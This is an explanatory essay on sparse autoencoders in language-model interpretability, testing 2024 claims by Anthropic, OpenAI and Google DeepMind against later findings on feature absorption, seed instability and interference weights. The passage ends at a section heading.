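# What was claimed for sparse autoencoders in 2024, and what became of the claims

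## What a sparse autoencoder does and what was published

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger network as a short list of active "features". The larger network is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Someone who reads the passages that activate a feature can often give it a name, such as "Arabic script" or "errors in computer code". The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to understand trained networks by breaking them into parts that are easier to understand.

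Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published work of this kind between October 2023 and July 2024. Companies, newspapers, investors and online commentators drew large conclusions from it, often describing it as opening a black box.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that a language model's makers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. But they have no way to tell what the recorded numbers mean.

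### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a simple unit that adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The obvious way to study these neurons is to record what each one responds to.

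The plan fails because so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An older image-recognition network has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a unit that responds to a single concept monosemantic. To see how common this problem was, one of the team scored neurons and sparse-autoencoder features for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the scorer could not guess what it represented.

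### Superposition

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and the strength of the concept as the distance along that direction. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are almost at right angles. A model that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can store more concepts than it has dimensions, but with some interference, since each active concept makes others look slightly active too.

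Three concepts in two dimensions can show how this works. Korean text, citations and HTTP requests each get an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet, at 120 degrees to the other two. The activations are the sum of the arrows for the concepts present. Projecting that sum onto a concept's arrow gives the reading for that concept. An arrow projected onto itself gives 1, and onto either of the others gives the cosine of 120 degrees, which is -0.5.

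| Concepts present | Korean text | Citations | HTTP requests | With negatives cut to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean text | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean text and citations | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the interference is all negative, so setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct readings exactly. This operation, called a ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With two concepts present, both come back at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

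So the scheme works only if concepts rarely occur together, which is what sparsity means here. If each of the three concepts is present independently on half of all inputs, two or more occur together on half of all inputs, and the scheme is useless. If each is present on 5% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of them. Most concepts in real text, such as HTTP requests, are present on far fewer than 5% of inputs.

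Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, and some learned to store more features than they had dimensions. Given five features that were always active and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, and for a purely linear network, doing so is provably never worth the interference.

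These were toy networks on invented data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Superposition is also not the only way to get a polysemantic neuron, so a polysemantic neuron alone is weak evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a calculation for a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss (the usual measure of prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss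 of ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

### From activations to features, step by step

If the hypothesis is right, the activations contain the concepts as directions that nobody knows in advance. The activations alone are not enough to recover the concepts, because infinitely many combinations fit. In the triangle, there are two numbers and three unknowns, and because the three arrows cancel, adding the same amount to every concept changes nothing. The activations for "Korean text at strength 1" are therefore identical to those for "Korean text at 2, citations at 1, HTTP requests at 1". The assumption that few concepts are active at once picks out the first combination.

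*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that finding both the directions and the strengths under that assumption is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. The "dictionary" is the learned list of directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, solves the problem approximately, using little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger methods for two reasons: it can handle billions of examples, and a stronger method might find features that the language model itself, built from simple layers, cannot access.

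Training begins with a collection of activations. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text and record its activations at one chosen place; Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion of these lists. The SAE then learns to take in each list, express it through a few active features, and rebuild it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version in a few lines, which in slightly simpler letters are:

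z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The top line is the encoder. x is the list of d activations for one token, and b is a learned offset that the encoder first subtracts from x. E is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and each row measures how well the activations match that feature. The list c holds one learned number per feature, and a negative number makes weak matches come out as zero. The result, z, is a list of n feature strengths, where n is usually much larger than d. After the ReLU, none of them is negative and most are exactly zero.

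The middle line is the decoder. D is a second table of learned weights, whose columns are the feature directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds back the offset b to get x̂, the rebuilt activations.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which has two parts. The first, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ penalizes feature activity more, so fewer features are active and the reconstruction is less accurate.

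If the triangle's three arrows are both the rows of E and the columns of D, and b and c are zero, then Korean text alone gives z = (1, 0, 0), a perfect reconstruction, and a loss of λ. Korean text with citations gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstructed arrow points in the right direction but is half the correct length, so the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.25 + λ.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a concept is present, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose one concept is present at strength 1 and the SAE outputs strength s. The loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest when s is 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the SAE minimizes its loss by outputting 0.9 instead of 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. With the basic loss, an SAE could also reduce the penalty by making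 every strength tiny and every direction in D very long. Their loss prevents this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

The training loss rewards accurate rebuilding from few features, but it doesn't measure whether those features make sense to people. Researchers hope that features which do the first well will also do the second. Templeton and colleagues call the objective a proxy for the interpretability they want. Gao and colleagues describe a case where the proxy fails completely. An infinitely large SAE with one active feature per token could rebuild every possible list of activations perfectly by having a separate feature for each, and nobody would learn anything from it.

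After training, people or another language model name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and proposing a description, which they can then check. Bricken and colleagues had Claude write a description from some examples and then use only that description to predict how active the feature would be on text it had not seen. They had a better check for a few features whose concepts a computer can recognise without help. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining the model neuron by neuron would not have revealed this feature.

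### The publications

Four releases carried the technique from a miniature model to commercial ones.

- 4 October 2023: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic took apart a language model with a single layer, turning 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the SAE they studied most closely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, from a separate group, had appeared the month before.
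- 21 May 2024: Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized commercial model, with up to 34 million features. They worked on the residual stream, the running total of all earlier layers' outputs, halfway through the model.
- 6 June 2024: OpenAI released Gao and colleagues' study of GPT-4 together with a public summary, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). Their SAE drops the L1 penalty and simply keeps the k strongest features on each token.
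- 31 July 2024: Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced a free collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma 2 models, whose weights anyone can download. The technical paper, by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, followed in August and describes SAEs that set each feature to zero below a learned threshold of its own.

Google released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models in 2025, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) records.

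### Six claims inside one phrase

The phrase "opened the black box" is hard to test because it covers several different claims, and a reader can move from one to another without noticing. For example, Ryzhenkov and Volkov of Palisade Research condensed a summary of the Claude 3 Sonnet study from notes for discussions with policymakers. In two short paragraphs, the summary moves from extracting features to mapping them to adjusting them to control the model. It hardly overhypes the results, which it calls "early but promising", but evidence that researchers can extract a feature is not yet evidence that they can control anything with it.

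At least six claims are in play. Any of them could hold while its neighbours fail, so each needs its own test.

1. Some features can be named. This asserts only that good examples exist, and hand-picked examples are a fair way to support it. (A statement about the typical feature would need a random sample.) The researchers have to show that the concept is present whenever the feature is active. Ideally they also show the reverse, that the feature becomes active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure.

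2. The features are the model's own units. People could agree on a name for every feature and still be looking at a convenient description imposed from outside. Bricken and colleagues declared themselves agnostic on the point. One reason for doubt is that the features change with the size of the SAE. With 512 features, theirs had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. It is not obvious which of these counts, if either, belongs to the model. Lieberum and colleagues avoid prejudging the matter by calling the SAE's units "latents", and save "feature" for whatever concepts the language model may really contain.

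3. The list is complete. That would mean a feature for every concept the model uses, at every layer. A single SAE covers one place in the model, and its number of features is something the researchers fix before training starts. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the true number and did not know how they would recognise a full set.

4. Adjusting features controls behaviour. Researchers can overwrite one strength in z with a value of their choosing, decode, add back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild, and let the rest of the model run. This is called steering or clamping. If the output changes in the expected way, the feature has a causal effect. Control is a taller order: the intended change should appear across many prompts, and the model should remain as competent as before at everything else.

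5. SAEs beat simpler tools. Older methods can also find and use directions in activations. A linear probe, for instance, is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property. An SAE needs no labels and may turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is also, as Lieberum and colleagues say, far more expensive and difficult to train. A demonstration with an SAE alone cannot show that the expense was worth it. For that, someone has to give the same job to both methods and compare the scores.

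6. The features explain how the model computes its answers. A list of active features is a snapshot of one layer at one token. An explanation has to say how those features bring about the ones in the next layer, and so on up to the output. Bricken and colleagues called decomposition "just the beginning of the work". Even then there is a gap between explaining one answer and explaining the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, put attribution graphs, which trace why a model behaved as it did on one specific example, on one side of that gap. On the other they put an account of the model's circuits that would let researchers reason about its behaviour more broadly.

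## The claim that superposition was no longer the main obstacle

Anthropic's interpretability researchers set out to solve the problem of superposition. In May 2023, their leader, Chris Olah, described resolving it as the foundation for the work they hoped to do later, in *Interpretability Dreams*. That October, in the post presenting the one-layer study, Anthropic wrote that the team felt, for the first time, that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science".

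The engineering challenge was to scale the method from a one-layer model, where it had worked, to models that were many times larger and substantially more complicated. The statement was therefore a forecast based on one very small model. The wording elsewhere in the post is milder: breaking neurons into features "has the potential to move past that roadblock".

The part of the forecast about scaling was correct. By June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had both extracted interpretable features from commercial models. When Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet results in May, Olah told the *New York Times* that lots of other challenges lay ahead, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

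Olah explained this change at more length in July 2024, in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A year earlier, Olah would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem, followed perhaps by the difficulty of understanding a very large model as a whole. Since then researchers had made "very significant progress" on superposition, and Olah now saw five more hurdles before the final challenge of understanding the network.

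Olah was ranking superposition against other worries, not claiming that it was solved. According to the July note, superposition had been so worrying because researchers who could not find a model's concepts had trouble even starting on the later problems. The new obstacles did not block one another in that way, so people could work on several at once. Olah also wrote of "the basic form of superposition", meaning many concepts packed into the activations at one place in the model. Other forms were still on the list of problems.

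Readers of shorter texts could easily miss that qualification. An undated information sheet from Anthropic has a section headed "Overcoming the Challenge of Superposition", but the sheet says only that people can work out what a model is "thinking" to "some limited degree". *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, had already warned that researchers blamed superposition for so many of their troubles that people might mistake a solution to superposition for a solution to the whole field.

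### What remained unsolved in May 2024

In the long limitations section of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues described some limitations as superficial, such as having trained their SAEs on text that included no chatbot conversations. They described others as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the main obstacle was engineering rather than science.

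Two of these challenges are forms of superposition that an SAE at one place in a model cannot fully undo. In the first, cross-layer superposition, a concept is spread over several layers. This can happen because training scores only the model's final predictions, not which layer does what. If layers 17 and 18 each do half the work of recognising sarcasm, an SAE trained only on the output of layer 17 can capture only half the concept. Templeton and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using the residual stream, which is a running total of the layers' outputs, so an SAE placed after layer 18 receives both halves. But wherever the SAE is placed, some concepts will be only partly built at that point. The team did not think those could be interpreted properly, and wrote that they did not yet know how to solve this.

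Attention superposition concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They determine which earlier tokens matter to the present one and what to copy from them. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and she", the model has to link "she" to "Marie Curie". Templeton and colleagues expected that many such jobs are spread across several heads and that each head takes part in many jobs, which would make it hard to study a job by looking at a single head. Polysemantic neurons pose the same problem. An SAE on the residual stream may show that information about Curie has reached "she", but it does not show how the model moved it there.

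Researchers also had no correct answer to check an SAE against. They could train only on a proxy, so they had no way to determine how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The team ran into this problem when it replaced the L1 penalty with another one to reduce shrinkage. The new penalty improved the measured scores but made the features less interpretable, and the team did not know why.

The theory was also less secure than the announcements implied. Templeton and colleagues were "pretty persuaded" that features and superposition were useful ideas, but said the theory "still isn't that tested". They thought it quite plausible, for instance, that some features take up more than one dimension.

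In the July 2024 updates from Anthropic, Olah tried to work out how much damage that would do. *Toy Models of Superposition* had not separated two ideas. The first is that every concept is a single direction. The second is that concepts add up, so the activations for two concepts together are the sum of the activations for each, and making a concept stronger lengthens its vector without changing its direction. Olah thought the second idea mattered far more. He thought researchers would have to start over if it were false, but most of their work would need little change if only the first were false.

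Days of the week may be a concept with several dimensions. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may be more natural to think of the days as points on a continuous curve than as seven separate concepts. Infinitely many directions could then be called features, none with a special status, but an SAE can list only a finite number of them.

### Features that fail to activate

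Even at a single place in the model, it was unclear whether SAEs had found the concepts the model itself uses. One way to test this is to take a feature that seems to represent a clear concept and look for cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

In the July 2024 updates, Anthropic's researchers had a version of Claude rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to concepts such as brain science and transit infrastructure, then checked whether the matching features from the Claude 3 Sonnet study were active. The features did not fit the team's loose descriptions of them. The researchers found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic, but they could not tell whether this explained all the mismatches.

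One cause of such gaps was the training objective. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose a concept with indisputable labels, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, with a few words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They recorded the activations on that word, trained linear probes to predict the letter from them, and looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

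One of the Gemma Scope SAEs had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Yet it was inactive on the word "short", which the model could spell. A second feature, for the word "short" itself, was active instead. It pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as strong, so it added about the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

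Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model was using that component. When they switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for S over other letters dropped sharply. The drop largely disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature before switching it off. The specific "short" feature had absorbed part of the general "starts with S" feature, a phenomenon they named feature absorption.

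The basic SAE loss shows why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1 on the word "short". An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has an L1 penalty of 2λ on that word. A single feature pointing diagonally between them would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of only about 1.41λ, because the sum of the two directions has length √2 by Pythagoras. On other words beginning with S, the penalty is the same either way. Merging the concepts therefore lowers the loss, but the SAE must then keep the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include the "starts with S" direction twice.

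This happens whenever one concept implies another, which is common. For example, every spaniel is a dog and every theorem is mathematics. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case, and confirmed it with an experiment on artificial data. They gave an SAE four concepts at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the SAE merged the two as described above. The data contained no superposition, so this failure to find the right units cannot be put down to how tightly a language model packs its concepts.

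On real models, they counted a case as absorption only if every "first letter" feature was inactive, the linear probe still classified the letter correctly, and one other feature pointing partly in the letter's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. They divided the number of such cases by the number of words the probe classified correctly. This rate probably understates absorption, because it leaves out words where several features share the absorbed concept and words where the main feature is only weakly active. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. The rate was higher in SAEs with fewer active features per token and in SAEs with more features in total. The higher rate in larger SAEs counts against the idea that the remaining work was engineering, because the natural engineering response to an incomplete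 SAE is to build a larger one.

Absorption may be repairable. Chanin and colleagues suggested sparsity penalties that take account of hierarchy, and *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to build hierarchy into the SAE itself, still using their first-letter test to measure success. But a better design would not fix the SAEs that companies had already published. In those, a feature named "starts with S" could mean "starts with S, except for some words that nobody has listed".

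### Features that change when the SAE changes

If SAE features were the model's own units, the choice of SAE should not matter much. A larger SAE should find everything a smaller one finds, plus some rarer concepts. In practice, a larger SAE also splits some of the smaller one's features into several, as happened with the base64 feature. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for tokens beginning with a lowercase l. A coarser SAE might have had a single feature for both.

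They did not regard this kind of splitting as a problem in itself, because both halves are easy to recognise and either level of detail might be useful. Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested something close to the idea that splitting eventually stops and the smallest pieces are the model's true units. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues report that the second SAE broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", so a feature in a large SAE can be a compound of several simpler concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, which reports the same finding. Canonical units would be a single correct list of building blocks that any good method should arrive at.

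Paulo and Belrose ran a more direct test. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features. The only difference was the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights.

The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs one to one, making the overall match as close as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the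 Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One had the description "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and a language model using only that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying the passages where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but a researcher who trains only one SAE will miss interpretable features that training with another seed would have found.

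This seems to contradict the October 2023 announcement, in which Anthropic described features as "largely universal between different models". The type of SAE explains some of the difference. Earlier researchers had found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds on GPT-2, using smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than those that keep only the k strongest features, as OpenAI's do. The low figures are therefore a more direct challenge to OpenAI's SAEs than to Anthropic's. However, agreement also fell as SAEs grew, though it rose with longer training. The largest SAE in Anthropic's 2024 study had 34 million features, far more than any in this test, so we can't safely assume that training it with another seed would produce the same features.

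*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to worry less about the raw percentages. It estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would reappear in a newly trained SAE, across many seeds, models, layers and SAE designs. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually, and most of them responded to rare surface details of the text.

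Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features were more than noise. Different SAEs covered the same small regions of activation space with different sets of directions. Similarly, two people can describe the same positions on a flat sheet of paper using different axes, one pair horizontal and vertical, the other diagonal. Neither pair is a property of the paper itself. On an artificial dataset containing concepts that took up several dimensions, the SAEs recovered the region each concept occupied but divided it up differently with each seed. This is what one would expect if the multidimensional features that Olah described in 2024 are real.

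So the seed results are evidence against treating a list of SAE features as an inventory of the model's concepts. They are much weaker evidence against the view that SAEs pick up real structure. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activation space, without claiming that the model "truly" uses each one.

### Features from models that have learned nothing

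A stronger objection would be that the features come from the text and have little to do with what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on models with random weights, which cannot predict text. If the features from these models score as well as those from trained models, a good score is no evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

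They used Pythia models of several sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one version, they replaced every parameter with random values of the same average size and spread as the originals. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each word, even when a word was repeated. They then took 100 random features from each SAE and had a language model write a description of each. Given passages with some tokens highlighted, the language model then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens were the ones on which the feature was active.

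The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control scored near chance, as expected. Several standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models. In the smallest models, the descriptions scored noticeably worse with random weights, so the test still distinguished trained models from random ones at that size.

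The best reply is that the scoring method gives high scores to features that are easy to describe, and the easiest to describe are those active on a single word. A network with random weights can produce such features because it still treats each word consistently. If a feature is active only on "file", the description "the word 'file'" will get an excellent score whether or not the model understands files.

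Heap and colleagues' own data support the reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random models that the scores had missed. Features in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers deal with more abstract ideas, whereas features in random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

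The control was also older than some of the reaction suggested. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a random version of their one-layer model. Many of its features responded to single words. Others responded to apparently arbitrary bits of computer code or mathematical notation, and the researchers could find no sensible meaning for them. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone could supply. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the automated scores separated trained from random models in that study. They added evidence that the separation can disappear in larger models with many layers.

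A high average description score is therefore not proof that an SAE has found the model's learned concepts. The result does not affect the comparison between features and neurons, because both came from the same trained model and were compared only on how easy they were to interpret.

### The connections between features

Even if a future SAE avoided all these problems and recovered exactly the concepts that a model stores, researchers would still need to know how one layer's concepts produce the next layer's. Superposition also makes this hard to work out, and Templeton and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that they were increasingly worried about this problem.

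The triangle of three concepts in two dimensions illustrates the problem. If a network's only job were to pass Korean text, citations and HTTP requests from one layer to the next through a two-dimensional bottleneck, the connection from each concept to itself ought to be 1, and every other connection ought to be 0. But interference between the arrows would add a connection of −0.5 between every two different concepts. These connections would be a side effect of squeezing three concepts into two dimensions. Someone reading the numbers might wrongly conclude that the network had learned to treat Korean text as evidence against citations.

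Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights, and examined them in toy networks in a 2025 note. In one experiment, they packed 100 concepts into 20 dimensions and trained the network twice with different seeds. The meaningful connections were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated, which suggests a way to tell them apart from the meaningful connections. In a more complicated network, with 128 concepts in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of connection overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. The same overlap seems to occur in a real language model, in the connections from the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023.

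More reliable tests exist, but they take a lot of computation. One is to delete a connection and see whether the network performs worse. If it doesn't, the connection was probably interference. But the number of connections to test grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues already worked with tens of millions of features and feared they might eventually need billions. Rules that take less computation, such as keeping the connections with the largest average effects, looked promising on the toy networks when they gave more weight to the connections that mattered most.

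Researchers may also be able to ignore interference weights for some purposes. Olah and colleagues thought this likely for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because these connections don't help a model and training doesn't favor them. They were not fully convinced, and said the idea needed serious scrutiny. The connections do exist in the network, and one hypothesis is that they help explain why small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool it.

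Olah and colleagues warned that the note was preliminary and that readers should place little confidence in its claims. They wrote that interference weights, which are the effect of superposition on the connections between concepts, "may be the fundamental bottleneck" for understanding a model's circuits as a whole. Anthropic had announced in October 2023 that the main obstacle was engineering. Less than two years later, some of the same researchers thought it might be superposition again, in a part of the network that SAEs do not address.

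The October 2023 claim is defensible if "solved" means that superposition no longer stops researchers from getting started. Before SAEs, they had neurons they mostly could not interpret, and afterwards they had millions of candidate features, many of them meaningful, from commercial models. The evidence does not support the stronger reading, that SAEs undo superposition and recover the model's original concepts. Absorption alone rules that out for the SAEs of 2024, because they could fail to recover the right concepts even when there was no superposition to undo.

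## The claim to have mapped the concepts inside Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic presented the Claude 3 Sonnet study to the public in a post called *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic wrote that it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet" and called this the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model".

The word "mapping" was fairly literal. Each feature has a direction, so researchers can measure how close two features are, and features close together tended to have related meanings. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the team found features for Alcatraz, the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*, which is set in the city.

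Anthropic also stated the limits of the work, mostly in the last paragraphs of the post. It said that the features were "a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model", and that finding the full set with the same methods would take far more computation than training Claude had taken. Some journalists reported the first of these limits. Axios' *Shedding light on AI's black box* (2024), for example, said that the research captured only a fraction of the models' concepts. But Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, the undated information sheet, reuses the "Mapping the mind" heading and mentions "many millions of features" without warning that these are a small subset.

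The "first ever" claim seems accurate for published research, since earlier SAE studies used smaller models and OpenAI's GPT-4 study came out about two weeks later. The count of "millions of concepts" needs more checking.

### How many features there were

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on the same activations, from the middle of the model. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

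| Features in the SAE | Dead | Live features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Almost 22 million of the largest SAE's 34 million features never activated in the test. It had eight times as many features as the middle-sized SAE, but only about 4.3 times as many that activated. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of inactive features.

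Other public counts vary. The *New York Times* report, which Business Standard ran as *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, gave a count of roughly 10 million. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* repeated that figure and attributed it to Anthropic's post, which says only "millions". Olah wrote in July 2024 of an SAE that had "resolved 13 million features". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet.

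None of these sources explains the differences. Ten million could be 11.7 million rounded down. Thirteen million would fit the largest SAE if about 61% of its features were dead instead of 65%. A recount on a larger sample of text could lower the share that far, because a feature that is active once in every 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 10 million. Amodei's figure fits only if it includes the dead features.

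Even the number of live features is not the number of concepts, because a larger SAE can split one feature into several, which is called feature splitting. The smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Some of the growth did come from new concepts. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. But nobody has published a figure for how much of the growth came from new concepts and how much from finer divisions of old ones.

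On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, which is less than one in 39,000 of the live features in the largest SAE. With these features, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. The reconstruction error accounted for the remaining variance, up to 35%. Because variance uses squared distances, a typical error could be up to 59% as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean (the square root of 0.35 is about 0.59).

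The percentage of variance explained does not show how much the missing part affects the model's performance. OpenAI's comparable test on GPT-4 suggested that the effect is large. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute.

### How Claude scored the features

Templeton and colleagues began their case for the features with four examples: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. For each feature, they took about 1,000 places in the training text where it was active and had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well their description of the feature fitted the text. The scale ran from 0, for an irrelevant description, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the words on which the feature was active.

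Strong activations consistently scored well, but weak ones did not. The transit feature, for example, was weakly active on assembly instructions about which holes to use for which parts. The team suggested that the model might use weak activations for loosely related ideas, as when other San Francisco landmarks weakly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They also suggested that the SAE might be separating concepts imperfectly, or that the descriptions might be slightly wrong. The team was not too worried, because the strongest activations have the most effect on what the model does.

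Templeton and colleagues chose these four features for their straightforward meanings, so that Claude could score them reliably, and didn't present them as a fair sample. They also put 100 random features and 100 random neurons through the describe-and-predict test from the one-layer study, this time with Claude 3 Opus. The features did significantly better on average. Most features also didn't simply duplicate a neuron. In a random set from the smallest SAE, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

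This is good evidence that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, but neurons are a low standard, since the median neuron in the one-layer model had scored zero. We also can't infer from a better average how many of the 11.7 million live features have one clear meaning. Heap and colleagues later found that SAEs trained on models with random weights can also get high scores from automated descriptions.

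The most convincing individual cases are those in which the researchers tried to disprove their own description of a feature. One feature was active when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in a set of English walking directions, which suggested that it did not detect spelling mistakes in general. It also responded to errors other than misspellings, such as division by zero and invalid inputs to functions. The team concluded that it represented a broad variety of errors in code, and suspected that many other features represented other kinds of errors. Researchers can test dozens of features this way by hand, but not millions.

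### Concepts without a feature

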